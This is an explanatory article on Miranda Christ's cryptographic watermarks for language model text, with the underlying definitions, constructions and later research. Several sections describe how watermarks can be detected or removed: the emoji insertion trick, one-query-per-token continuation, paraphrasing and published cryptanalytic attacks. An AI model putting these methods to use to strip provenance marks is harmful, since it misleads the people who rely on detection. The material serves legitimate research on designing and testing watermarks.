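# Miranda Christ on cryptographically undetectable watermarks for language model text

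## Who Miranda Christ is and how text watermarking works

Miranda Christ is a cryptographer who works on watermarks for text written by language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the model's operator places in the text so that a detector can recognise it later. Others had already proposed such watermarks when Christ, Sam Gunn of UC Berkeley and Or Zamir, then at Princeton, defined a cryptographic standard for them and gave a construction with a proof that it meets the standard. Their paper, *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), describes a watermark that only someone with a secret key can notice. The key is a random string shared by the generator and the detector.

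Christ did her doctorate at Columbia University, where the cryptographer Tal Malkin and the complexity theorist Mihalis Yannakakis co-advised her. In spring 2026, Christ described herself on her university page as a final-year student. By June, Malkin's page listed her as a graduate, with a thesis titled "Cryptographic Watermarks for AI-Generated Content". Neither page lists a later employer.

Before she worked on watermarks, Christ wrote papers on topics such as anonymous messaging and how privacy protections in the US Census affect the representation of minorities. She spent the spring of 2023 at the Simons Institute, a centre in Berkeley for the theory of computing, and returned in the summer of 2025 for a programme on cryptography. For much of 2024 and 2025 she also worked at Google, under Mariana Raykova and Jonathan Katz.

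In spring 2026 she and Malkin taught a graduate seminar on cryptography and AI. The course page, Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026), asks students to adopt a "cryptographic mindset" by spelling out what the adversary can do, writing down the definitions and assumptions, and proving what is achievable under them. The first lecture left students with the question of what to do when the practical defences have no provable guarantees and the provable ones are impractical.

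### Where the randomness is

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. OpenAI's GPT had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in 2022, according to *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave that November while on leave at OpenAI. The model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The soup was" it might give "hot" 40 percent, "cold" 20 percent and "delicious" 15 percent, and divide the remaining 25 percent among all the other tokens. The server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the server draws a special end token.

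In this picture, the model is deterministic, since the same prompt and preceding text always yield the same probabilities. Only the draw of the next token is random. Operators can reduce this randomness with a parameter called temperature, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token.

A watermark can therefore be embedded in the random draw that selects each token. If each of 200 tokens were a choice between two equally likely options, the model could have written any of 2^200 texts, a number with 61 digits, and most of them would have served the user about equally well. An operator who influences which one is written can leave a pattern that nobody would notice from reading one text. A list of the first hundred prime numbers has no room for a watermark because there is only one right continuation at every step.

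Watermarking changes only the draw and leaves the model's internal parameters as they are. Christ said on the podcast Zero Knowledge that this makes watermarking lighter to run than cryptographic methods that deal with the model's whole computation.

### Guessing from style

The older approach is to leave the output unchanged and look for traces of machine writing afterwards. Some detectors compute a statistic such as perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Others are themselves models trained to tell human prose from machine prose. All of them depend on a difference between human and machine prose that nobody controls, and Christ and colleagues collected examples of how easily they could be evaded in 2023. One research group trained a paraphrasing model whose rewrites got past the commercial detector GPTZero, the academic detector DetectGPT and OpenAI's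 own tool. Prompting the chatbot to write something that would evade detection could be enough to get past GPTZero.

The opposite error, flagging human writing as machine-generated, can harm the writer. News outlets had already reported on students wrongly accused because of detector results, and such accusations fell more often on non-native English writers. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) notes that GPTZero's makers explicitly say nobody should use its results to reprimand students.

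Christ and her co-authors also predicted that identifying machine-written text by its style would become hopeless as machine prose converged on human prose. That has not happened so far. In his 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson says he mainly sends colleagues who suspect their students to Pangram, a detector that does not use watermarks, as a first line of defence.

Even a classifier with a good track record may repeatedly flag a particular student, because its false-positive rate is an average over the human writing its makers tested, and that sample may not have covered writing like hers. With a keyed watermark, the randomness comes from the choice of key instead. For any text written without knowledge of the key, however odd its style, a designer can hope to calculate in advance the probability that a randomly chosen key matches it, and to make that probability as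 small as she likes.

### The red-green list

Christ and her co-authors credit *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), with the first language model watermark that has any formal guarantee. Katz, who later supervised Christ at Google, is one of its authors. Before each token, the program uses the preceding text to seed a pseudorandom number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program raises the probabilities of the green tokens somewhat and then draws as usual. Anyone who knows how the lists are generated can rebuild them from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens.

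If the lists split the vocabulary in half, a writer who has never heard of them picks green tokens about half the time, so 200 tokens of her prose contain about 100 green ones. The count behaves like the number of heads in 200 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. If the program multiplies the weight of every green token by 7/3 and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, a green share of 50 percent becomes 70 percent, and 200 tokens contain about 140 green ones. That is 5.7 standard deviations above the 100 expected by chance, an excess that coin tosses would produce about once in a hundred million tries.

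Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of four standard deviations, which gives a false alarm chance of about 3 in 100,000. Their strictest rule bans red tokens outright, so 16 tokens are enough to reach the threshold, because all 16 are green when the expected number without a watermark is 8, with a standard deviation of 2.

The method needs text where more than one next token is plausible. If 99 percent of the probability sits on a single red token, the boost in the example lifts the green share from 1 percent to about 2.3 percent. This is a poor signal, and the program now departs from a near-certain token more than twice as often as before. The paper's examples of such text are the sentence about the quick brown fox and the opening of a loop in computer code.

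More generally, watermarking slightly changes the model. In their slides, Christ and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified scheme that uses one fixed pair of lists, red and green. If "banana" is on the red list, the model tends to avoid the subject of bananas. A person whose own essay repeatedly mentions bagels might be falsely accused of using the model if "bagel" is on the green list. A later scheme addressed such false accusations by adding a distinctness condition to the detection step, but the model's avoidance of certain subjects is still a problem.

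Drawing fresh lists at every token spreads the bias around, so no word is disfavored everywhere, but it does not remove the bias. Suppose the original model is evenly split between "big" and "large" at some point in the text, and "big" is green there while "large" is red. A user who submits the same prompt 200 times will see "big" about 140 times instead of 100. If she knows roughly what the unmarked model would do, she can do the detector's calculation herself without the key.

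Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the impact on quality as negligible, and they may well be right for many uses. Christ and her co-authors reply that people now use these models for so many things that any noticeable change is liable to do harm somewhere, and that the developer of a leading model is unlikely to degrade it on purpose.

### Aaronson's keyed draw

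Aaronson had worked out a way around the problem in the autumn of 2022, before the red-green paper appeared, though he never published a paper about it. He left the probabilities alone and changed only the source of randomness for the draw.

His source is a pseudorandom function, a standard tool in cryptography. It uses a secret key and always returns the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key consists of λ random bits, where λ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the scheme is to break. An efficient test with free access to either the keyed function or a truly random one must answer "keyed" with almost the same probability in both cases. The difference must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any inverse power of λ.

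At each position, the program appends each candidate for the next token to the last few tokens and feeds the result to the function, which returns a number r between 0 and 1. If the candidates are all equally likely, the program picks the one with the largest r. The choice looks uniformly random to an outsider, but the key holder can recompute r for every token of the finished text and see that the values are unusually high.

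When tokens have unequal probabilities, picking the largest r would ignore them, so the rule is to pick the token with the largest $r^{1/p}$, where p is the token's probability. (In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from 2025, Aaronson calls his method the Gumbel Softmax scheme.) A small p makes the exponent large, which brings $r^{1/p}$ close to zero, so unlikely tokens are seldom picked. In fact, each token is picked with probability exactly p. If r is uniform, then $-\ln(r)/p$ behaves like the waiting time on a clock that rings at random with rate p. The token with the largest $r^{1/p}$ is the one whose clock rings first, and each clock rings first with probability proportional to its rate. The rates here sum to one, so that probability is p.

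To detect the mark, the key holder adds up $\ln(1/(1-r))$ over all the tokens. In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In watermarked text, a token chosen from k equally likely candidates contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k on average, because its r is the largest of k random numbers. With two such candidates at every position, the average is 1.5. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens then scores about 300, while ordinary text of the same length scores about 200 with a standard deviation of 14. That is a gap of about seven standard deviations, even though the watermark leaves each token's probability unchanged. When there is only one candidate at every position, the average contribution is 1 and there is no signal.

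The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities, which a teacher checking an essay wouldn't have. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson had also considered storing every output in a database. He thought that might be necessary in high-stakes police cases, but a lookup service could reveal how other people were using the model, and it would be hard to distinguish text that GPT alone had produced from text that anyone might produce, such as a list of primes. OpenAI's leadership decided against releasing the watermark, mostly because they feared customers would dislike it, by Aaronson's account. Google and Anthropic have since deployed closely related schemes.

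The scheme's weakness is that the function always gives the same numbers for the same preceding tokens, and a user can arrange for those tokens to repeat. Suppose she asks the model, in twenty separate conversations, to write a fixed sentence followed by "heads" or "tails", and the model is evenly split between the two. The original model gives her a mixture. The watermarked model makes the same keyed choice each time, so she gets the same answer twenty times, which would happen with fair draws about once in half a million attempts. Christ and colleagues therefore describe Aaronson's guarantee as conditional, with the two models indistinguishable only as long as no two outputs share a stretch of text of a certain length.

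A user who chooses her own prompts can break that condition whenever she likes. Christ, Gunn and Zamir asked whether a watermark could work without it. The key holder would have to be able to detect the mark, but someone without the key should be unable to tell the marked model from the original, even after sending many prompts and choosing each one based on the earlier answers.

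## What it means for a watermark to be undetectable

In the version of their paper published at the learning theory conference COLT in 2024, Christ and colleagues name their formal definitions as the main contribution over earlier work. They define a watermarking scheme as three programs. The first picks a secret key at random. The second takes a prompt and uses the key and the language model to generate a marked response. The third, the detector, takes a text and the key, but not the prompt, and outputs "true" or "false".

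### Soundness, completeness and a guessing game

Soundness requires that the detector have only a negligible chance of answering "true" on text unrelated to the key, meaning any text fixed before the key is chosen at random.

Completeness means that the detector recognises marked text. It cannot hold for responses such as a list of primes, which leave no room for a mark, so Christ and colleagues require detection only when enough randomness went into the response. They measure this randomness by the response's empirical entropy, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the original model gives exactly this response to the prompt. In the soup example, "hot" had a probability of 40 percent and contributes 1.3 bits, while "delicious", at 15 percent, contributes 2.7, and these bits add up over the whole response. A scheme is b(L)-complete if the detector has only a negligible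 chance of missing a response of length L with at least b(L) bits of empirical entropy.

High average entropy over everything the model might write would be a simpler condition, but it isn't enough to make a watermark detectable. Suppose a model ends its response immediately 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes 100,000 random bits. Its average entropy is more than 1,000 bits, but 99 percent of its responses are empty, and no detector can tell whether an empty text came from the model.

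The definition of undetectability is a game. An observer, meaning any program that runs in time polynomial in λ, can send prompts to two text generators. One is openly the original model. The other is either the original model again or the watermarked one, and the observer has to guess which. It can send as many prompts as its running time allows and choose each one after reading the earlier answers. At the end it outputs 1 or 0. If D stands for the observer, Wat for the watermarked generator and sk for the key, the scheme is undetectable when every such D satisfies

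$$\left|\Pr[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Model}} \to 1] - \Pr_{sk}[D^{\mathrm{Model},\mathrm{Wat}_{sk}} \to 1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

The observer may know exactly how the watermark works. Only the key is secret.

### One token, one response, many responses

Several watermarks preserve the model's probabilities in some sense, but it matters over how much text they do so. Aaronson's keyed draw preserves them only for a single token, because the same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice.

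A stronger guarantee covers one whole response. The generator can store a list of random numbers and use a new one at each position, so that the response as a whole follows the model's distribution. But if the generator reuses the list for the next response, the responses together no longer follow that distribution. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, a 2024 paper, mentions an extreme case in which the operator fixes all the randomness and the model can produce only one response to each prompt. Each response looks normal on its own, but a user who enters the same prompt twice gets the same response both times.

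Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, turned this into a statistical test. They examined a scheme by Rohith Kuditipudi and co-authors that starts each response at a random place in a fixed list of n numbers, so a given prompt can produce at most n different responses. After m queries, the expected number of different responses is n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^m). With a list of 256 numbers, 256 requests for the opening of a story would yield about 162 different openings, whereas an unmarked model would almost always write 256. Gloaguen and colleagues found the watermarks easy to detect across seven variants from three families, using only prompts and responses.

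*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that, under the existing ways of choosing the random numbers, repeats are inevitable once a user sends enough queries. This also applies in principle to Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme, but they guarantee that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with λ, so any feasible number has at most a negligible chance of producing a repeat.

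This strongest guarantee also means that the watermark does not reduce quality in any way an efficient program can measure. Suppose a program grades answers to mathematics questions, and the original model gets 80 percent right while the watermarked one gets 79. An observer could put 100,000 questions to each model and compare the grades. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.2 percentage points, so the observer could detect the one-point gap and win the game. If no efficient observer can win, there is no such gap. The same reasoning applies to every efficiently computable test, including tests of many responses together, such as how varied they are.

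The argument doesn't cover a measure of quality that depends on the key, or one that no efficient program could compute. In *Lecture 7*, their notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Mantri and Wang (2026) call undetectability a proxy for quality, which is hard to define directly. Undetectability is also more than quality requires, since a watermark that a determined statistician can find might still do readers no harm. If an operator published the key, anyone could detect the watermark, but the text would be as good as before for every purpose unrelated to the key.

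### How the scheme works

Christ and colleagues first rewrite tokens as bits. GPT-4 had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to label each one. The generator uses the model's token probabilities to compute p(1), the probability that the next bit is 1 given the bits so far.

Suppose for now that the generator and the detector share a random number u between 0 and 1 for each bit. The generator outputs 1 if u is at most p(1), and 0 otherwise. If p(1) is 0.7, it outputs 1 with probability 0.7. The detector, which has access to u but not p(1), adds ln(1/u) to the score for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1−u)) for every 0. As in Aaronson's scheme, unrelated text scores 1 per position on average. In marked text, ones tend to go with small u and zeros with large u, so the average rises to 1 + ln(2)·H, where H is the entropy of that bit.

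Empirical entropy is the right measure here because it determines how much the watermark raises a text's score. If the generator wrote a 1, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and p(1), so ln(1/u) behaves like ln(1/p(1)) plus the score of an ordinary bit. The same holds for zeros. A marked text therefore scores like an ordinary text of the same length, plus ln 2 times its own empirical entropy.

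The remaining problem is to supply new values of u for every response. A pseudorandom function can compute them from the key, a bit's position and a seed that differs for each response. If the seed were a counter, the operator would have to keep track of it across all users, and the detector would have to try every value. A random seed would need no counter, but the detector would still have to learn it somehow, and writing it into the text would be as conspicuous as adding the word "watermark". The solution is to use the opening of the response itself as the seed:

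1. Draw bits from the model in the normal way, and add up their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, take everything written so far as the seed.
3. For each later bit, compute u from the key, the seed and the bit's position, and output 1 if u is at most p(1).

A response that ends before the total reaches λ has no watermark. The detector isn't given the seed's length, so it tries every prefix of the text as the seed and scores the remaining n bits. It answers "true" if any score exceeds n + λ√n. For text of L bits written without the key, the chance of a false alarm is provably at most L·(4/5)^λ.

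Two responses with the same seed would also share their values of u. In *Lecture 8* of the same MIT course, Gao and Wang (2026) describe the obvious test of sending the same prompt twice and checking whether the outputs match. But a prefix becomes a seed only when its probability is at most 2^−λ, so the generator has at most that chance of producing any particular earlier seed. The chance that response t repeats an earlier seed is therefore at most (t − 1)·2^−λ.

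A user might try to force a repeat by asking the model to begin with the opening of an earlier response. If the model complies, it gives each of those tokens a probability close to 1, so they add almost nothing to the entropy total and the generator keeps drawing normally after them. The heads-or-tails test that exposes Aaronson's scheme also fails here, because the fixed sentence uses no entropy and the coin word still comes from a real random draw.

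The more responses the operator expects to generate, the longer the seed must be. A sample essay in the slides by Christ and colleagues has a 40-bit seed. At that length, the bound would allow up to a 45 percent chance of at least one repeated seed over a million responses. With 128 bits, the bound is below 10^−14 even for a trillion responses.

The rest of the proof replaces the keyed function with a truly random one. Any efficient observer who noticed the swap would have broken the pseudorandom function. Such functions exist if one-way functions do (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), which is among the mildest assumptions in cryptography. Older work on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text, usually had to assume that the text contained enough entropy, because the encoder could only draw samples and could not measure how much entropy it had collected.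 A language model's operator sees every probability and can therefore calculate that amount.

### How much text it takes

Ignoring the seed, 1,000 bits of ordinary text (about 59 tokens) score about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 32. With λ = 10, the detection threshold is 1,000 + 10√1,000, or about 1,316. Marked text of the same length scores about 1,693 if every bit is a fair coin toss, with one bit of entropy, so the detector catches it. At 0.1 bits of entropy per bit, it scores about 1,069 and the detector misses it. Longer marked text is easier to detect because the signal grows in proportion to length, while the threshold's margin grows only with the square root of length. At 0.1 bits of entropy per bit, the average score crosses the threshold at around 20,800 bits, or 1,200 tokens. At one bit of entropy per bit, 208 bits are enough.

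These are averages, and the theorem requires considerably more entropy. It guarantees detection, except with negligible probability, for responses with at least (4/ln 2)·λ√L bits of empirical entropy. Half of that allows for the entropy that the seed uses up. The other half has to lift the score over the threshold with a margin for chance variation. For a 1,000-bit response and λ = 10, the requirement is about 1,825 bits of entropy. A thousand fair coin tosses supply only 1,000, so the proof doesn't cover even the easy case above. At λ = 128, a response of pure coin tosses would have to be about 32,000 tokens long to meet the requirement, and one with 0.1 bits of entropy per bit would have to be a hundred times longer.

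I don't read this as the length a working detector needs, and the algorithm allows the operator to use different numbers for the seed and the threshold.

With a 128-bit seed and the threshold from the example, the chance of a false alarm on a complete response would be at most about 1 in 50,000. Nearly all of that comes from prefixes that leave only one or two bits to score.

The dependence on length may be avoidable. Christ and colleagues also give a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy however long the text is. It generates whole responses until a keyed function of the response outputs b zeros in a row, and the detector checks for the zeros. But a false alarm rate of one in a million (b = 20) takes about a million generations per response. They left open whether a scheme could be sound and efficient without requiring more entropy as the text grows. In practice, longer texts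 do have more entropy. Linguists have found that entropy per word stays roughly constant through a text, and Christ and colleagues report the same for the responses of popular language models.

An excerpt from the middle of a response lacks the seed, so a second version of the scheme divides the response into blocks. The opening is the seed for the next block, and once that block contains enough entropy, it becomes the seed for the one after it. Two complete consecutive blocks are enough for detection. The detector tries every stretch of the excerpt as a seed and every possible end for the block that follows. This gives up to L³ combinations, each of which could cause a false alarm, and the entropy requirement doubles to (8/ln 2)·λ√L. The 2023 pseudocode numbered the bits from the start of the response, and nobody can recover that numbering from an excerpt. The COLT version restarts the numbering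 with each block.

### Answers with little entropy

Some responses cannot carry an undetectable watermark. If a response has at most t bits of empirical entropy, the original model gives it at least once in 2^t tries on average. At 10 bits, that is at least once in 1,024 tries, often enough for an observer to measure the response's frequency and notice if a watermark changed it.

Gao and Wang give the example of a model that answers with one fixed string half the time. Soundness requires the detector to reject this string for almost every key. To make all its answers detectable, the generator would have to stop giving that string, and a user would notice after a few prompts.

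When text has some entropy but not much, a better detector can help. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) analyses schemes of Aaronson's type. For a repeated choice between two tokens, where the rarer has a small probability β, its bound implies that the text length needed for detection grows roughly as 1/β, compared with roughly 1/β² for the plain sum of scores, ignoring logarithmic factors.

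A long text can also have high total entropy but very little in each token. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) points out that the 2023 scheme can handle such text if a large enough block stays unchanged. Later undetectable schemes that tolerate scattered edits generally needed a constant fraction of the tokens to have entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size (17 bits for GPT-4). Many tokens in natural language have far less.

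Mazor and colleagues reduced this to a single bit in a constant fraction of the tokens, over a long enough stretch. Their generator draws two candidates for each token from the model and hashes each to a 0 or a 1. If the bits differ, it picks the candidate that matches the next bit of a pseudorandom code, an error-correcting code whose codewords look random without the key. If the bits agree, it picks either candidate at random. Because the code bits look like coin tosses, each token keeps its original probability. When the model is evenly split between two tokens, the hash of the chosen one matches the code bit five times in eight on average, instead of four, which is a weak signal that accumulates over many tokens.

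The mark survives if an attacker replaces randomly selected tokens, up to any fixed fraction below half, with substitutes chosen in advance (from a table of synonyms, for instance). Proving that it survives random deletions requires either a stronger code than anyone has built or an assumption about the prompt that Mazor and colleagues call rather unrealistic for natural language.

They also show why one bit of entropy per token can't protect a watermark against unlimited edits. Suppose the response is a string of "Zero" and "One", each equally likely. An attacker who changes up to half of the tokens can reach half of all possible strings. Either the detector misses some of those strings, or it flags at least half of all strings and is no longer sound.

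### Unlimited computing power, and one token at a time

An observer with unlimited computing power can always detect a sound watermark that marks a noticeable share of responses. The observer collects responses from the original model and from the generator that may be watermarked, then runs the detector on them with every possible key. If the generator is watermarked, the right key flags many of its responses and hardly any from the original model. For a 128-bit key and a prompt whose responses are nearly always marked, about 2,560 responses are enough for the proof. The watermark is protected by the amount of computation needed to try 2^128 keys.

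The last limit is that a user can remove any undetectable watermark if she can fix the start of a response and have the model continue from there. She asks for a response and keeps only the first token, then asks for a continuation, keeps only the first new token, and repeats until the text is complete. Each token must follow the original model's probabilities almost exactly, or an observer could repeat the request many times and see the difference. The assembled text therefore has the original model's distribution, and by soundness the detector almost never flags it. In the 2023 scheme, this happens because every request restarts the entropy count, so the generator never starts marking the text.

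This takes one query per token, and the user pays for the growing prefix each time. Christ and colleagues estimated that an 8,000-token text would cost $960.36 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, compared with $0.48 for generating it normally. Nearly all of the difference comes from the repeated charges for the prefix, so the cost grows with the square of the length. A 1,000-token essay would have cost about $15 instead of 6 cents. ChatGPT did not let users fix the start of a response, but OpenAI's Playground did. Users could also ask the model to begin with a given text, though it might not comply.

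## Watermarks that survive editing or release of the model

People who want to remove a watermark are more likely to edit the text, by swapping words, cutting sentences or having another program paraphrase it, than to make one query per token. A watermark is robust if the detector still recognises the edited text, but a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers. The changes may be limited to replacing symbols, or may also include inserting and deleting them. They may be random or chosen by someone, perhaps with access to the detector or even the key. If the developer releases the model itself, users can also change its parameters.

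The 2023 scheme tolerates cropping but very little editing, because one wrong bit in the seed gives the detector unrelated values of u. If an editor flips each bit with a probability of 1 percent, a 128-bit seed survives intact 28 percent of the time. At 10 percent, it survives about once in 700,000 times. A shorter seed would survive more often but repeat sooner.

A user can also break the watermark by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. Designers can defend against that pattern, for instance by computing the randomness from every second token only. But Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, knew of no defense against emojis at random places for any scheme that computes its randomness from the preceding text.

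### The text as a damaged codeword

Their alternative starts from error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. The redundancy usually makes codewords easy to spot. For example, a code that repeats every bit three times produces strings such as 000111000, which don't look random. In a pseudorandom code, the tool that Mazor and colleagues later used, only the key holder can detect the redundancy, and can do so even when the codeword is damaged.

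To watermark a response, the generator makes a fresh codeword and uses its bits in place of random ones. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 0.7 probability of being 1. If the code bit is 1, the generator outputs 1. If the code bit is 0, it outputs 1 with probability 0.4. Code bits look like fair coin tosses, so the output is 1 with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7, the same as without the watermark. In this example, the text bit matches the code bit 80 percent of the time. The match rate rises to 100 percent when 0 and 1 are equally likely and falls to 50 percent when only one value is possible.

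The finished text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and editing only adds more noise. The detector needs no seed and checks whether the text looks like a damaged codeword. Long responses contain several codewords, so an excerpt that includes one of them is enough for detection. Anyone who could tell the marked model from the original could also tell codewords from random strings, which the code rules out.

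### Secret parity checks

Christ and Gunn built such a code from parity checks. The key is a list of secret checks, each naming t positions in the codeword, and the bits at those positions must include an even number of ones. The encoder has a set of g fixed strings that pass every check. It combines a random selection of them by addition modulo 2, which preserves the checks, and then flips a fraction of the bits at random. (It also adds a fixed random string, which the detector subtracts again. Otherwise a text of all zeros would pass every check under every key.)

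If each bit has been flipped with probability p, a check still holds when an even number of its bits were flipped, which has probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2p)^t.$$

With 10 percent of bits flipped, a check on three bits holds about 76 percent of the time, against 50 percent for unrelated text, and it takes about 61 checks to reach four standard deviations above chance. With 30 percent flipped, the check holds only 53 percent of the time, and the same confidence takes about 3,900 checks. The detector in the paper requires a wider margin to make its error rate negligible, so it would need roughly 230 checks with 10 percent of bits flipped and 950,000 with 30 percent.

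An outsider who knows the fixed strings but not the checks faces a system of linear equations. Each codeword bit gives one equation in g unknowns, which record the strings the encoder selected. Without errors, g independent equations would be enough to solve for the unknowns. If 10 percent of the equations are wrong, a random set of 200 has only about a 1 in 1.4 billion chance of being entirely correct. The learning parity with noise assumption holds that no efficient program can even distinguish such noisy codewords from random bits. Under this assumption, the operator can publish the strings so that anyone can make codewords but only the holder of the checks can detect them.

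The published strings must not reveal the checks either. Christ and Gunn offer two ways to ensure this. The first assumes that finding a sparse relation planted among random-looking strings is also hard, which is called the planted XOR assumption. The second uses so few strings that they are almost exactly random, but the noisy equations then have fewer unknowns and must resist much stronger attacks, namely any that runs in time around 2^√m, where m is the number of unknowns. The planted XOR assumption is the less settled of the two. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper's first version had used it at settings where it was false, and Christ and Gunn changed the settings without losing any results.

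Larger checks are harder for an attacker to find but more easily broken by noise. A codeword of 131,072 bits has about 4 × 10^14 possible three-bit checks, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. At 10 percent noise, a check on 17 bits holds only 51.1 percent of the time. Christ and Gunn let the check size grow like the logarithm of the codeword length n, about as fast as it can while the code still tolerates a constant error rate. An exhaustive search then takes about n^(log n) steps, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential.

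### Random changes and paraphrasing

Christ and Gunn proved that the watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, provided the text has enough entropy. It can also survive random deletions at any constant rate below one. To handle deletions, they encode each code bit as the majority of a block of random bits. A block of 101 coin tosses has on average about eight more of one outcome than of the other, and losing a random part of it usually leaves the majority unchanged. The detector cuts the remaining bits into equal pieces and takes the majority of each. The pieces line up only roughly with the original blocks, but the underlying code can correct the resulting errors.

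The blocks have to be much longer than the number of code bits, so a 1,000-bit codeword turns into well over a million bits. The proof for deletions also assumes that the text doesn't repeat words too often.

This was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate a constant rate of errors, and it defeats the random emoji trick. The theorems do not cover a paraphraser who chooses what to change, adds words or moves sentences around.

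Low entropy makes the watermark hard to detect even before anyone edits the text. Suppose one bit in ten is a fair coin toss and the others are fully determined. The text then matches the codeword in 55 percent of positions, and a three-bit check holds 50.05 percent of the time. Reaching four standard deviations above chance would take about 16 million checks. The 2023 scheme could detect unedited text with that much entropy after about 20,800 bits.

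### Insertions and better-informed attackers

Inserting one bit at the start of a text shifts every later bit by one place, so nearly every parity check uses the wrong positions. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra addressed this in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) by using a large alphabet, in which each symbol can carry information about its position. Their code survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even when an adversary chooses them. But a large alphabet requires a lot of entropy in each token, and realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word.

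*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), which Christ co-wrote, considers attackers who can submit texts to the detector. Such an attacker can damage a text until the detector barely accepts it, then flip single bits and see which flips change the answer. Over many queries, this could reveal which positions the secret checks use. The paper shows that a simple change to the Christ–Gunn code protects it against efficient attackers with this access, though only if they edit by substitution.

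All of these codes hide a sparse pattern and can be attacked with the n^(log n) search. Two 2025 papers, including *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, proved that a replacement can't be built from general-purpose cryptographic tools, such as public-key encryption, if it uses them only as black boxes. Robustness at a constant error rate therefore needs a more specific assumption than the one-way functions behind the 2023 scheme.

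In *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) proposed a new hardness assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. Their construction takes an ordinary code, such as the Reed–Solomon code, whose codewords list the values of a low-degree polynomial at many points. It shuffles the positions, relabels the symbols at each position, and adds random errors. The shuffle and relabellings are secret and are the same for every codeword. The conjecture is that the scrambled codewords look random for any linear code with no short parity checks. The key holder reverses the shuffle and relabellings, then runs the ordinary decoder.

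There is no known n^(log n)-time attack on the conjecture. If it is true, the code tolerates a constant rate of edits over a binary alphabet, even when the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. The operator could therefore let anyone run the detector without making the watermark easier to remove. However, the guaranteed edit rate is small. It shrinks roughly as α^7 for text with α bits of entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides the rate by about 128.

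The evidence for the conjecture is encouraging but limited. The conjecture follows from an earlier one that cryptographers had used for private database lookups. For small alphabets, on the order of log n codewords are provably almost indistinguishable from random strings. Christ and colleagues also found that all three kinds of scrambling are necessary, because leaving out any one allows an attack on some codes. They don't know how to make the encoder public.

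Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, construct a public encoder for binary codes that tolerate edits, under Christ and Gunn's original assumptions. They use a random walk that copies the current bit of a string at each step, then tosses a coin to decide whether to move to the next bit. After an insertion, walks through the old and new strings tend to realign, so k edits become at most about k² substitutions with reasonable probability, and an ordinary pseudorandom code can correct those. But the tolerable edit rate is 1/n^γ, where n is the codeword length and γ is a positive constant, so it shrinks as the codeword grows. With γ = ½ and a million bits, that is one edit per thousand bits.

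### An attack at realistic sizes

These theorems describe what happens as the security parameter grows, but an operator has to pick actual numbers. Christ and Gunn had left several sizes open for the parity-check code, so in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed codewords of up to 2^17 bits and checks on 3 to 14 bits. They report that an attacker can detect the watermark with about 2^22 (four million) operations, which takes a laptop well under a second.

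One of their attacks recovers some of the secret checks from the public strings. Another exploits a shortcut in generating keys. For three-bit checks and the longest codewords, the shortcut makes about 130,000 rows of the public key by adding pairs of 1,311 random rows. There are only about 860,000 such pairs, so many rows are identical, and the corresponding codeword bits agree 82 percent of the time at 10 percent noise, far more often than chance. The shortcut comes from a simplified variant that Christ and Gunn used to explain their proof. Wang and colleagues give a key generator that makes such repeats much rarer.

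A third attack removes the watermark by working out which bits the encoder flipped. For text, it takes around 2^73 operations, which is beyond most attackers but well short of the 2^128 that cryptographers usually aim for. Reaching that level would require codewords longer than 2^24 bits. A 32,768-token output can hold only about 2^20 bits, even at a generous 32 bits per token.

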